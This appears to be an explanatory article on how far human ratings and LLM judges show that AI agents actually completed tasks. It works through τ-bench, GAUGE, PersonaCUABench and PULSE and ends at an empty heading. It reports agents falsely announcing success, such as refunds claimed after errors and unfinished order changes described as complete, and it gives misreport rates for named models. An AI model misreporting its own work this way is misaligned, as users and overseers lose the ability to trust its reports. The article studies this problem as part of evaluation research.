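# Human ratings as evidence that an AI agent did its task

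## What counts as success for an AI agent, and how people judge it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, using a website or changing a customer's order. A chatbot only produces text, which its reader can judge, but an agent also changes things outside the conversation. It acts "without constant human intervention", as the American standards body ANSI (2026) puts it, so often nobody has watched every step. To find out whether the agent did the job, developers often ask people. Customers give star ratings, panels read conversations, and experts accept or reject the finished work. How strong these judgments are as evidence is a measurement question, and most of the terms for discussing it are older than AI agents.

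Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a $54 water bottle. An agent looks up the order, asks a question or two, and replies that the refund is on its way. The customer thanks it and gives it five stars. Did the agent succeed?

The agent's own message saying it issued the refund is the weakest evidence, because a language model can write the same message after the payment system has returned an error. The customer's five-star rating is better evidence, but only that the customer was pleased. The customer had little to go on except the message, since the money may take days to arrive. The shop's database provides more direct evidence, because someone can check whether it contains a $54 refund for that order. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes between an agent's statement that it has booked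 a flight and the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A **verified outcome** is a result someone has checked against the state of the world (a database record, a test suite, a clock) rather than anyone's impression. A **satisfaction rating** is a score for how good the interaction or result seemed to the rater. **Approval** is the wider term for any favourable human verdict, including stars, thumbs-up, votes and acceptance of the work.

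People can rate an agent highly when it failed its task, or poorly when it succeeded. For example, an agent that politely refuses a refund because the customer asked after the shop's deadline has done its job, but may well get one star.

### Checking the records

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way of checking outcomes in customer service that later work on agents has used widely. A language model plays the customer and follows a hidden instruction. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. Under the shop's rules, the only correct final state of the database is one where the agent has processed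 the return and changed nothing else.

When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the final database is identical to the correct one and searches the agent's messages for the information the customer needed, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Its tone and the order in which it looks things up don't affect the score. An agent that also exchanged the office chair would score 0, even if the customer liked talking to it.

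Other kinds of work have their own checks. For coding, evaluators can check whether an agent's changes pass a test suite and measure whether developers finish sooner with the agent's help.

These checks have gaps too. Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient, since an agent could return the bottle without first getting the confirmation that the policy requires. A check should give a positive result exactly when the agent has really succeeded, a property that *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls "outcome validity". The paper also describes a trivial agent that returns nothing and still passes a task, presumably because the correct response was to change nothing, even though the agent could not have looked anything up or interpreted the ticket rules.

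A database also doesn't record whether the agent was rude. Anthropic's guide gives an example in which an agent handles a frustrated customer's refund and is checked in several ways. The ticket must read "resolved" and the refund "processed". The agent must have verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. An **LLM judge**, a language model that scores an agent's work in place of a person, then assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. *What is AI agent evaluation?*, an IBM overview by Stryker and Shmueli-Scheuer, also lists task completion and user satisfaction as different metrics. Measuring both is fine, but reporting satisfaction as completion is misleading.

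### Who the judges are and what they can see

A **human judge** here means any person whose verdict goes into an agent's score. Four kinds come up repeatedly, and they differ mostly in what they can see.

*Users* know better than anyone else what they wanted. They see the agent's messages and whatever result reaches them, but usually not its interactions with its tools. The simulated customer in τ-bench has the same limited view. According to Anthropic's guide, user feedback is sparse and self-selected, skews toward severe problems and rarely includes a reason, but it does reveal problems the developers hadn't anticipated.

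*Lay raters* have no special training and read a record of someone else's task. Unlike the customer, they won't find out later if a refund fails to arrive. Researchers decide whether to show them the tool calls (the commands the agent sent to the database, and the replies).

*Trained annotators* work from written guidelines and may have the complete log and a statement of the goal. With the log, they can notice, for example, that a refund command returned an error two lines before the agent reported success. The work is slow, and annotators miss details when they are tired.

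*Expert reviewers* examine the product itself, as when a programmer reads the code or a lawyer reads the contract. They can spot faults that no test covers, and they know rules that customers don't. Yao and colleagues suggest that when human evaluation is necessary, end users should judge whether the agent resolved the problem and domain experts should judge whether it followed the rules.

An expert who reads only the agent's closing message knows little more about the refund than the customer does. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) reach a similar conclusion about LLM judges in *GAUGE*, an audit of how companies score customer-service agents. They conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence, not on how capable the model is. When a person checks the database for the refund, the result is a verified outcome rather than an impression.

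### Reliability and validity

Two judges may disagree about the same conversation, or one judge may change their mind on a second reading. **Judge variance** is how much verdicts on the same work vary with who judges it, or when. **Reliability** is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same work agree, so high variance means low reliability. **Validity** is how well a judgment measures what it is supposed to measure.

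Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings from a mercury thermometer vary by 0.1°C either way, and readings from an infrared one vary by 0.4°C, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. If the factory had printed the mercury thermometer's scale three degrees too high, its readings would be just as consistent but all wrong.

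Human judges can go wrong in the same way. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity but warn that good agreement does not guarantee validity, because two observers may share a prejudice. Even without a shared prejudice, people judging an agent can agree on a wrong rating if they read and believe the same false sentence. Caban (2026) applies the point to agent evaluation in *Measurement Without Validity*, arguing that a panel's perfect agreement about a distorted input shows only that its members all saw the same distorted input.

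### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two judges agree, but it includes agreement by chance. To adapt an example from Artstein and Poesio, suppose two judges each pass 95% of tasks at random, without reading anything. They will both pass a task 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both fail it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so they will agree 90.5% of the time. A real pair with 90% agreement would be doing slightly worse than that.

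Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement that judges achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is less agreement than expected by chance.

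Here is an invented example. Two judges each score the same 100 agent tasks as pass or fail.

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A passes** | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| **Judge A fails** | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| **Total** | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 60 + 25 = 85 tasks, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge passes and fails tasks. By chance, both would pass a task with probability 0.68 × 0.67 = 0.456 and both would fail it with probability 0.32 × 0.33 = 0.106, for a total of about 0.561. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561), or about 0.66.

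Whether a kappa of 0.66 is good depends on which convention one uses. A common scale labels anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". McHugh, in a guide to kappa for health researchers, finds the usual labels too lenient and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. Caban thinks the common scale has no special authority for AI evaluation and proposes minimums of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system goes into use. Those minimums are for a different coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, but alpha for this table is also about 0.66, so the two judges' agreement falls just short of the lower minimum.

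Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains that it works for any number of judges, for ordered scales such as stars as well as for pass and fail, and when some ratings are missing. Kappa in its basic form ignores the order of a scale, so it treats four stars against five as the same amount of disagreement as one star against five. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give an example of ratings on a four-point scale where alpha is 0.76 if the calculation respects the order of the points and 0.48 if it treats them as unrelated labels.

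### False accepts and the base failure rate

In the earlier example of the two judges, someone now checks the records for the 60 tasks that both judges passed and finds that the agent failed 30 of them. Perhaps the refund command returned an error each time and the agent announced a refund anyway.

The **false-accept rate** is the share of a judge's approved cases in which the task had failed. If we treat the pair as a single judge that approves a task when both members pass it, the rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Kappa is still 0.66 because its formula doesn't use the records. McHugh points out that reading 85% agreement as roughly 85% accuracy assumes that the majority is right.

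A false-accept rate of 50% sounds damning, and it may be, but the number can't be interpreted alone. It has to stand next to the **base failure rate**, the share of all cases in the sample in which the task failed, whatever the judge said. To get that, someone has to check the other 40 tasks as well. Three of the possible results:

| Failures among the other 40 tasks | Base failure rate | False-accept rate | Ratio |
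|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 35% | 50% | 1.43 |

In the top row, the judges' approval is informative, because 70% of all tasks failed, compared with 50% of those both judges approved. Every task they didn't both approve had failed. In the middle row, approval is uninformative, because approved tasks failed as often as tasks picked at random. In the bottom row, approved tasks failed more often than tasks picked at random, so a manager who trusted the judges would do worse than one who ignored them. Bodhwani and colleagues report the same ratio, which they call relative risk, for the failures they measured among satisfied conversations.

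The base failure rate also affects the false-accept rate, even when the judge stays the same. Suppose a fairly good judge approves 90% of successful tasks and 30% of failed ones. If the agent fails 10% of its tasks, about 4% of the judge's approvals are false. If it fails half the time, the figure is 25%, and if it fails 80% of the time, 57%. Researchers therefore can't apply a false-accept rate from a difficult benchmark to an easy job without adjusting it. If they have added extra failures to a sample, the base failure rate for the comparison must come from that same sample.

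## Satisfied raters and failed tasks in customer service and computer use

Developers usually choose between two versions of a customer-service agent by having a language model play the customers and an LLM judge score the transcripts, then deploying the version with the higher score. They tend to trust the judge if its scores match people's. In GAUGE, Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon tested whether people's scores are themselves any guide to the agent's success. The test required a verified outcome for every conversation, which they took from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

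### How τ²-bench decides that a task failed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the online shop and the airline from the earlier benchmark and adds a telecoms company. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has six tools for reading it and seven for changing it. As before, a program compares the final database with the one correct handling would have produced, and checks that the agent told the customer what they needed to know. In the telecoms tasks, the customer also has tools, such as one for switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone, and a program checks whether the phone ends up connected.

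GAUGE uses only the shop and the airline. For the airline, every check is an ordinary program. For the shop, a language model also checks statements about the conversation, but this changed the result in only 113 of 2,537 runs, because a run with a wrong database already scores 0.

The scoring is strict. In one shop task, a customer wanted all their pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple polyester v-neck in size S. The agent verified the customer's identity, listed the options, and said that "both modifications" were complete. It made 12 of the 13 necessary tool calls correctly but left one pending order unchanged. It therefore scored 0, although human raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

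The simulated customer, not the agent, causes some failures. Annotators who reviewed conversations for Barres and colleagues found that the customer had made the task impossible in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline ones, for instance by asking for something that contradicted its own instructions. GAUGE used a different model to play the customers, so its rate may differ.

### What the panel's approval was worth

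Three lay raters read the same 150 transcripts and scored each from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages a customer would see, and they didn't know which version of the agent they were reading about or whether it had succeeded. Their scores agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79). The agent had failed 86 of the 150 tasks (57.3%).

Bodhwani and colleagues count a conversation as satisfied if its rating is at least 5. Forty conversations qualified, and the agent had failed 23 of them. The rest of this table follows from their totals:

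| | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated 5 or higher** | 23 | 17 | 40 | 57.5% |
| **Rated below 5** | 63 | 47 | 110 | 57.3% |
| **All** | 86 | 64 | 150 | 57.3% |

If the ratings had nothing to do with success, we would expect 22.9 failures among the 40 satisfied conversations.

A cut-off at 5 discards information, so GAUGE also reports two measures that use the whole scale. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the conversations by rating matches their order by outcome. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a perfect reversal. Here it was −0.147, so conversations with higher ratings tended to have slightly worse outcomes, but a value this far from zero would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the two were unrelated.

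The other measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1. The panel's AUC was 0.44, so if someone were shown one success and one failure and guessed that the higher-rated conversation was the success, they would be right 44% of the time.

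The raters also scored four other qualities, and none of them did any better:

| Quality | Average (of 7) | Rank correlation with success | Failures among conversations rated 5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.88 | −0.147 | 57.5% |
| Respect and tone | 5.26 | −0.118 | 63.6% |
| Clarity | 5.02 | +0.085 | 56.5% |
| Helpfulness | 4.10 | −0.129 | 63.3% |
| Willingness to return | 4.19 | −0.168 | 61.7% |

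The five ratings are so closely correlated that Bodhwani and colleagues treat them as roughly one impression, that the interaction felt good, measured five times. Helpfulness is the closest of the five to a judgment of whether the agent did the job, but it was no guide to that either.

The written instructions told the raters to score "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great to deal with without solving the problem. Nobody asked them whether the task was done. The panel is therefore good evidence about satisfaction ratings, which are what companies usually collect, but weaker evidence about whether people can spot a failure when they are looking for one.

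### Agents broken on purpose

Ratings that can't identify failed conversations might still identify a failing agent. To test this, Bodhwani and colleagues ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in twelve set-ups with the same instructions and tools, with 60 conversations in each. Eight set-ups had workable settings. The other four had limits that made success rare or impossible, such as a cap on the length of each output or on the number of steps in the conversation.

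The table below gives average ratings out of 7 from the human panel and from two kinds of LLM judge. The "proxy" plays an ordinary shopper and sees only the messages. The "policy-aware judge" also sees the tool calls and the customer's goal, and is instructed to put company policy and task resolution first. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Set-up | Tasks succeeded | Human panel | Proxy | Policy-aware judge |
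|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working set-ups (average) | 65% | 4.17 | 4.67 | 4.24 |
| Output cut at 96 tokens | 20% | 2.94 | 3.68 | 2.27 |
| Output cut at 72 tokens, 12 steps | 2% | 3.12 | 4.05 | 2.38 |
| Output cut at 48 tokens, ends at first error | 0% | 2.69 | 3.85 | 1.65 |
| Stopped after 6 steps | 0% | 4.64 | 4.87 | 2.70 |

The agent in the last row never completed a task, but people gave it the second-highest rating of all twelve, and the proxy ranked it joint first. To change an order in the shop, an agent has to verify the customer, find the order, make the change and confirm it. With only six steps, the conversation ends before the agent makes the change. Everything up to that point can be polite, relevant and correct, so a reader sees a helpful agent partway through a task.

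The other three broken agents got the three lowest human ratings. A cap on output length can cut off a confirmation halfway through, which a reader can see. People therefore noticed one kind of breakage but missed another, which is slightly more favourable to them than GAUGE's description of satisfaction as "nearly flat" while success collapsed. The correlation between human rating and success rate across the twelve set-ups, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.5.

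That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of −0.147 across individual conversations, unless the ratings within each agent's conversations were unrelated to success or tended to be higher for failures. The panel's transcripts appear to come from these twelve set-ups. If so, each agent's human rating is based on only about a dozen conversations, and 4.64 is a rough figure.

### What the judge could see

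The policy-aware judge gave the six-step agent 2.70, well below its score for any of the working set-ups. Bodhwani and colleagues also ran the judge on a much larger pool of about 3,700 conversations from 25 agents, built on models from six companies. The agents failed 40.2% of those tasks, but only 20.0% of the ones the judge approved. The judge had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the proxy, which received only the messages.

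It is tempting to set that 20.0% beside the panel's 57.5%, but the two figures come from different pools. On the panel's own 150 transcripts the contrast is much smaller:

| Judge | Conversations approved | Failures among them | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as proxy | 84 | 50 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 as proxy | 126 | 75 | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, policy-aware | 63 | 30 | 47.6% |
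| GPT-5.5, policy-aware | 57 | 29 | 50.9% |

(GPT-5.5 scores about a point lower than the others, so for that model a 4 counts as approval.)

Nearly half of the tasks that the policy-aware judges approved had failed, compared with a base failure rate of 57.3%. Approval was therefore associated with a lower risk of failure, but the reduction was much less than half.

The T-shirt order shows one way this happens. The policy-aware judge gave that conversation 7 out of 7, the same as the proxy. A missing tool call is harder to notice in a log than an error message because it leaves no entry. To catch the omission, a judge has to work out which orders needed changing and count them. The extra evidence did help in an airline example, where the agent rebooked a customer on the wrong flights and the customer said that was everything they needed. The proxy gave that conversation 7, and a policy-aware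 GPT-5.4 gave it 1.

This comparison doesn't fully support GAUGE's conclusion that access to evidence decides a judge's reliability. The policy-aware judge saw more evidence than the proxy, but it also answered a different question. The proxy was told to rate how the conversation felt and not to consider what the agent did behind the scenes. A fairer test would ask both judges whether the task was done and vary only what they can see. It would also include people who see the tool calls, a group that GAUGE lacks.

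### How far the panel result reaches

Forty satisfied conversations is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for 23 failures out of 40 is wide, from about 42% to 72% (Wilson's method). At the low end, satisfied conversations would fail about three-quarters as often as the average one. The panel's approval may therefore have been mildly informative, but it may equally have been mildly misleading. The data do rule out a strong signal, because if approval had halved the risk of failure, the false-accept rate would have been about 29%, well below this range.

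Bodhwani and colleagues also test the 57.5% against 20%, which they consider the most that a valid judge should wrongly accept, and get a p-value of 2 in 10 million. That test adds little, because 57% of tasks in the sample failed, so 40 conversations picked at random would very likely have a failure rate above 20% too.

The mix of conversations also matters. Much of the base failure rate presumably comes from the deliberately broken agents, which no company would knowingly use. The simulated customers also had assigned personalities, including a rude one, an anxious one and a sceptical haggler, and the proxy's average rating ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 depending on the personality. The agents succeeded equally often with the anxious customers and the hagglers (38% of the time), but the average ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points. If human readers reacted the same way, their ratings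 partly reflected the customer's mood.

And the raters were not customers. They read about other people's refunds, and the "other people" were language models.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, come closer to the real situation. They had 451 people, each following a written role, play the customers in 165 tasks from the original τ-bench, and then asked them whether the task had succeeded. Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the database check to be successful, about the same as the 67% for runs that passed it. They judged the other 33% of passing runs to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

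The agent passed the check in 63.6% of runs with human customers. If "successful" means the same thing in both percentages, about 38% of the runs that participants approved had failed, compared with about 36% of all runs. This is the same pattern as in GAUGE, and here the raters had taken part in the conversation and the researchers had asked them about the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the check. A program that requires an exact match with one final database can reject another valid solution, and a score of 1 does not distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal. They also mention that later audits found mistakes in this version of the benchmark's tasks and scoring. Correct refusals could explain some of the passes that people marked down, but not the failures that people accepted. Either the participants missed what had gone wrong in those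 cases or the check was wrong very often, and the published figures don't show how often each happened.

### Tutoring, airlines and stronger agents

GAUGE supports the panel result with several further figures, and most of them need a base failure rate that GAUGE doesn't give.

The only other figure from human raters is 38.7%, from mathematics tutoring. Bodhwani and colleagues took 50 conversations from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), in which paid online workers picked a maths problem, worked through it with one of nine AI tutors, submitted a final answer and rated the tutor from 1 to 10. The users themselves gave the tutor 8 or higher in 31 of the 50 conversations, and in 12 of those 31 the final answer was wrong. In one of the 12, the problem was to count the passes when 11 players each pass a ball three times to every other player. The correct answer is 330, but the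 tutor congratulated the student on an answer of 165, and the student rated the tutor 10 out of 10.

The base rate for those 50 conversations isn't published, but it can be estimated well from the larger dataset. Dou and colleagues list each tutor's share of correct answers, which add up to 281 correct answers in 427 conversations, so about 34% were wrong. The interval for 12 out of 31 runs from 24% to 56%, which includes that rate. High ratings were therefore about as uninformative as in customer service, but there is no sign that they made failure more likely.

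In the same figures, students of Phi-3 medium, a small Microsoft model, had the highest share of correct answers (79%), but its average rating, 5.67, was the second lowest. Across the nine tutors, the correlation between rating and correct answers is about 0.1. However, the students chose their own problems, and a wrong answer can be the fault of a careless student rather than a bad tutor.

GAUGE's most striking percentage is for the airline, where 325 of the 523 conversations rated as satisfied (62.1%) had failed. All the ratings behind this figure came from a proxy rather than people. GAUGE doesn't report how often the agents failed airline tasks overall, so it is impossible to tell whether the proxy's approval was uninformative or the tasks were hard.

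The base rate of failure, where it is available, can change how a result should be read. Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the model that played the shop's customers to show that their result didn't depend on one simulator. With the new model, 69.8% of the conversations that the proxy approved had failed, which they compare with the 20% ceiling. But the agents failed 79% of all tasks in that test. With the original simulator, the figures were 52.9% and 68%. In both cases, the conversations that the proxy approved failed somewhat less often than tasks overall.

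Then there is the question of stronger agents. Bodhwani and colleagues define an agent's "satisfaction surplus" as its proxy rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus its success rate. The caption of one chart states that every agent is rated more satisfying than it succeeds. Their own table of results contradicts this. Seven of the 25 agents have a negative surplus, and for the strongest ones it is close to zero:

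| Agent | Tasks succeeded | Proxy rating (of 7) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 5.60 | +0.40 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 51% | 5.62 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 5.57 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 5.79 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 5.97 | −0.04 |

(Bodhwani and colleagues ran most models at two randomness settings. The rows for Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are from the more random one.)

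The shrinking surplus doesn't mean that ratings become accurate as agents improve. It shrinks because the success rate rises toward a rating that was already high. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same rating, although GPT-5.4 succeeds twice as often. The danger is smaller for someone who uses only the best agents, since even an uninformative rating of an agent that fails 13% of its tasks would have a false-accept rate of only 13%. But someone who relied on the ratings to identify the best agents would have trouble telling the first four rows apart.

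### Rating the same task before and after checking

None of these raters found out what happened to the order or the booking. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has the same rater judge the work twice, first when the agent delivers it and again after seeing what changed on the website. The rater is a language model playing a user, so the experiment measures how evidence changes a simulated user's verdict.

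The agents in this benchmark operate a web browser. Of the 74 tasks, 38 involve finding information on live websites, and 36 involve actions such as ordering food or sending an email on copies of real sites. A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, plays 44 invented users, with an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a busy practical person in each of 11 fields. It receives the original task, asks the agent to do it in the words that user would choose, and answers the agent's questions. The agent receives only this conversation. Each task also runs once in its original wording. Nine models were tested as agents, for a total of 3,330 runs.

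For the action tasks, a program inspects the final state of the site. For the information tasks, a separate copy of GPT-5.6-terra checks a list of requirements. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements with the original wording and 44% when a simulated user made the requests.

At delivery, the simulated user sees the agent's final answer and the tabs it left open. It gives a rating from 1 to 5 and says whether it believes the task was done. On tasks that change a site (action tasks), it then sees the changes and answers again. Of the 800 action tasks that failed the check, simulated users believed at delivery that 56% were done. That fell to 27% after they saw the changes, and the average rating fell from 3.55 to 2.39. The AUC, which measures how well the rating separates passed from failed action tasks, rose from 0.62 to 0.76.

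The rating was therefore a much better guide to the outcome once the rater had seen the result. Li and colleagues still prefer the first rating as the measure of whether the agent served the user, because in some runs the agent stopped at the user's request. A user might ask for a draft of an email, or want to review a booking before the agent submits it. The agent complies, so nothing changes on the site, and the program marks the task as failed because the original instruction was to send the email or make the booking.

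The simulated user still has that original instruction when it rates the work a second time, and it marks the agent down for following the user's own request. Li and colleagues separate these cases among the 343 action runs that scored worse than the same agent did with the original wording:

| | Stops the user asked for | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of runs** | 138 | 205 |
| **Average rating at delivery** | 3.69 | 3.25 |
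| **Average rating after checking** | 1.86 | 2.42 |
| **Judged done at delivery** | 62% | 46% |
| **Judged done after checking** | 7% | 27% |

After checking, the simulated users gave lower ratings to agents that had followed instructions than to agents that had made a mistake. This is a serious flaw in the second rating, and Li and colleagues are right not to use it to measure service.

Looking at the site before judging can still help a user. The trouble arose because the rater was working from the benchmark's instruction instead of the user's request. A rater who saw the site and compared it with what the user had asked for could accept the unsent draft and still notice the missing booking. For the 205 other failures, where the two don't conflict, looking at the site cut the share of mistaken approvals from 46% to 27%.

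The first rating is also inconsistent when users ask the agent to stop before acting. In one task, a simulated older user wants to hire someone on a freelancing site but asks to confirm a fixed price before the agent sends any offer. MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both stopped before sending the offer, and both failed the check. The user gave MiniMax 5 out of 5 and DeepSeek 2 out of 5, although DeepSeek had prepared an $1,800 draft and said clearly that it had sent nothing.

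The check can also pass an agent that didn't finish its task. A user wanted a cheap place for a group to stay, and the original task included sending the listing to a group chat. The agent found a listing but didn't send it. The task still passed because the program checked only the search criteria.

False reports by the agent explain part of the high ratings at delivery. In 75 of the 205 other failures, the agent's closing message misdescribed the outcome. Those runs got an average rating of 3.47, compared with 3.13 when the message was accurate. After the simulated user had seen the site, the averages fell to 2.63 and 2.31, but the gap between them barely changed. Among action runs that lost points, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misreported the outcome in 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 6%.

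Success didn't guarantee a good rating. The agent met every requirement for a simulated user in 646 runs, and about a quarter of those runs were rated 3 or lower at delivery. With the original wording, fewer than one in ten were rated that low.

It is uncertain how closely real users' ratings would match these. Two human annotators rated the results for 22 of the tasks on the same scale. At delivery, each matched the simulated user's rating exactly in about 37% of cases and came within one point in nearly 80%. After checking the site, they came within one point in only 65%. The drop in approval after checking is large enough that it probably isn't peculiar to GPT-5.6-terra, but its size could be quite different among people.

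## Star ratings from 15,000 users of a coding agent

Almost none of the raters discussed so far needed the task done. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from software developers who were using an agent for their own work. Their method, PULSE, compares versions of an agent by how satisfied its users are. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University and at the company behind OpenHands, the open-source coding agent they studied. They first released the study in October 2025, so its models are now old, but it makes a strong case for user ratings.

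A typical coding benchmark gives the agent a fully specified problem, lets it work without intervention and scores the result. Real users describe part of what they want, look at what the agent did, correct it and ask for more. An agent that solves fully specified problems well may still handle this kind of guidance badly, and a benchmark without a user can't detect that.

### How the ratings were collected

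Chen and colleagues divide each session into "work segments". A segment begins when the user sends a command and ends when the agent stops working. The chat window then shows "rate the agent's performance" and five stars, so each rating applies to the piece of work the user has just received. If a user rates several segments in a session, the session's score is the average of those ratings.

The study covers more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. Among users whose work the researchers classified, most were fixing bugs or creating programs from scratch. The median session had ten user messages. Users rated only 1,747 sessions, about 5%, and gave an average of 4.07 stars.

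The researchers used these ratings in A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. One case study changed the agent's language model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, and then to GPT-5. Another showed some users the agent's plan. The third changed whether the agent keeps 80 or 120 steps in memory before condensing them.

### Using the sessions that nobody rated

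A plain comparison of averages is imprecise with so few ratings, so PULSE also uses the unrated sessions by predicting how their users would have rated them.

The prediction model uses 15 features of a session. A language model reads the user's messages and records their sentiment, the type of task, and signs of seven problems, such as a misunderstood request or unfinished work. The other features are the number of user messages and whether the session included each of five commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. One of these commands, "push", sends code to a shared repository. The researchers trained several models on the rated sessions, and the best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It did better than LLM judges that read the whole session.

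Treating predictions as if they were ratings would carry every error of the model into the result. The remedy is **prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions. PULSE uses a later variant with an adjustable weight, λ. For each version of the agent, the calculation is:

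estimated mean = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the rated sessions average 4.07 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.1 for those sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. The rated sessions look slightly better than the unrated ones, so with λ = 1 the estimate drops by 0.2, to 3.87. With λ = 0.5 it drops by 0.1, to 3.97.

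A model that predicts half a star too high for every session doesn't shift the estimate, because the extra half star appears in both averages and cancels out. The best weight λ depends on how closely the predictions follow the ratings, and it is 0 if the predictions are useless, so that only the ratings count. Good predictions narrow the confidence interval by removing some of the chance variation in which sessions happened to get a rating.

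To compare two versions, PULSE subtracts one estimate from the other. These are the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Change to the agent | Effect, ratings only | Effect, with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing the plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) |
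| Memory limit | +3.2% (−4.7 to +11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to +13.2) |

On average, the predictions made the intervals about 40% narrower. Two comparisons, the newer Claude model and the visible plan, were inconclusive from the ratings alone but became statistically significant with the predictions.

### Are the intervals really 40% narrower?

The random forest's predictions have a correlation of only 0.29 with the actual ratings, which is too weak to explain such a large gain. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much predictions can help. When unrated cases greatly outnumber rated ones, the variance of the estimated mean is approximately

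σ² × (1 − ρ²) / n

where σ² is the variance of the ratings, n is the number of ratings and ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance. A correlation of 0.29 therefore multiplies the width by √(1 − 0.084), or about 0.96. To narrow an interval by 40%, the correlation would have to be 0.8.

Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of prediction model. The third column below applies the formula to each:

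| Prediction model | Correlation with ratings | Narrowing expected | Narrowing reported (average and range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 2.9% | 4.0% (2.8 to 5.5) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 3.7% | 19.0% (1.0 to 50.9) |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4.3% | 39.5% (5.5 to 65.0) |

Logistic regression performed about as well as the theory predicts, and the two more flexible models did far better. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to how well the model explains the sessions in each test, but a 65% reduction would need a correlation above 0.9 in that test.

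A likelier explanation, though only a guess from the pattern, is that the same ratings were used both to train the model and to correct it. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, while logistic regression on 15 features can't. The forest's predictions for sessions it had already seen would look much more accurate than the 0.29 measured on held-out sessions, and the intervals would shrink without any added information. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this mistake on housing data in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. In the worst case, the intervals were about two-thirds narrower than the ordinary ones, but what should have been 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time.

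The two results that became significant with the predictions would no longer be significant if the intervals were only 4% narrower than those from ratings alone. The newer Claude model's advantage would run from about −3% to +13%, and the plan's from −2% to +8%. Users' preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 would still be significant, since it was already significant without any predictions.

### Users and benchmarks on GPT-5

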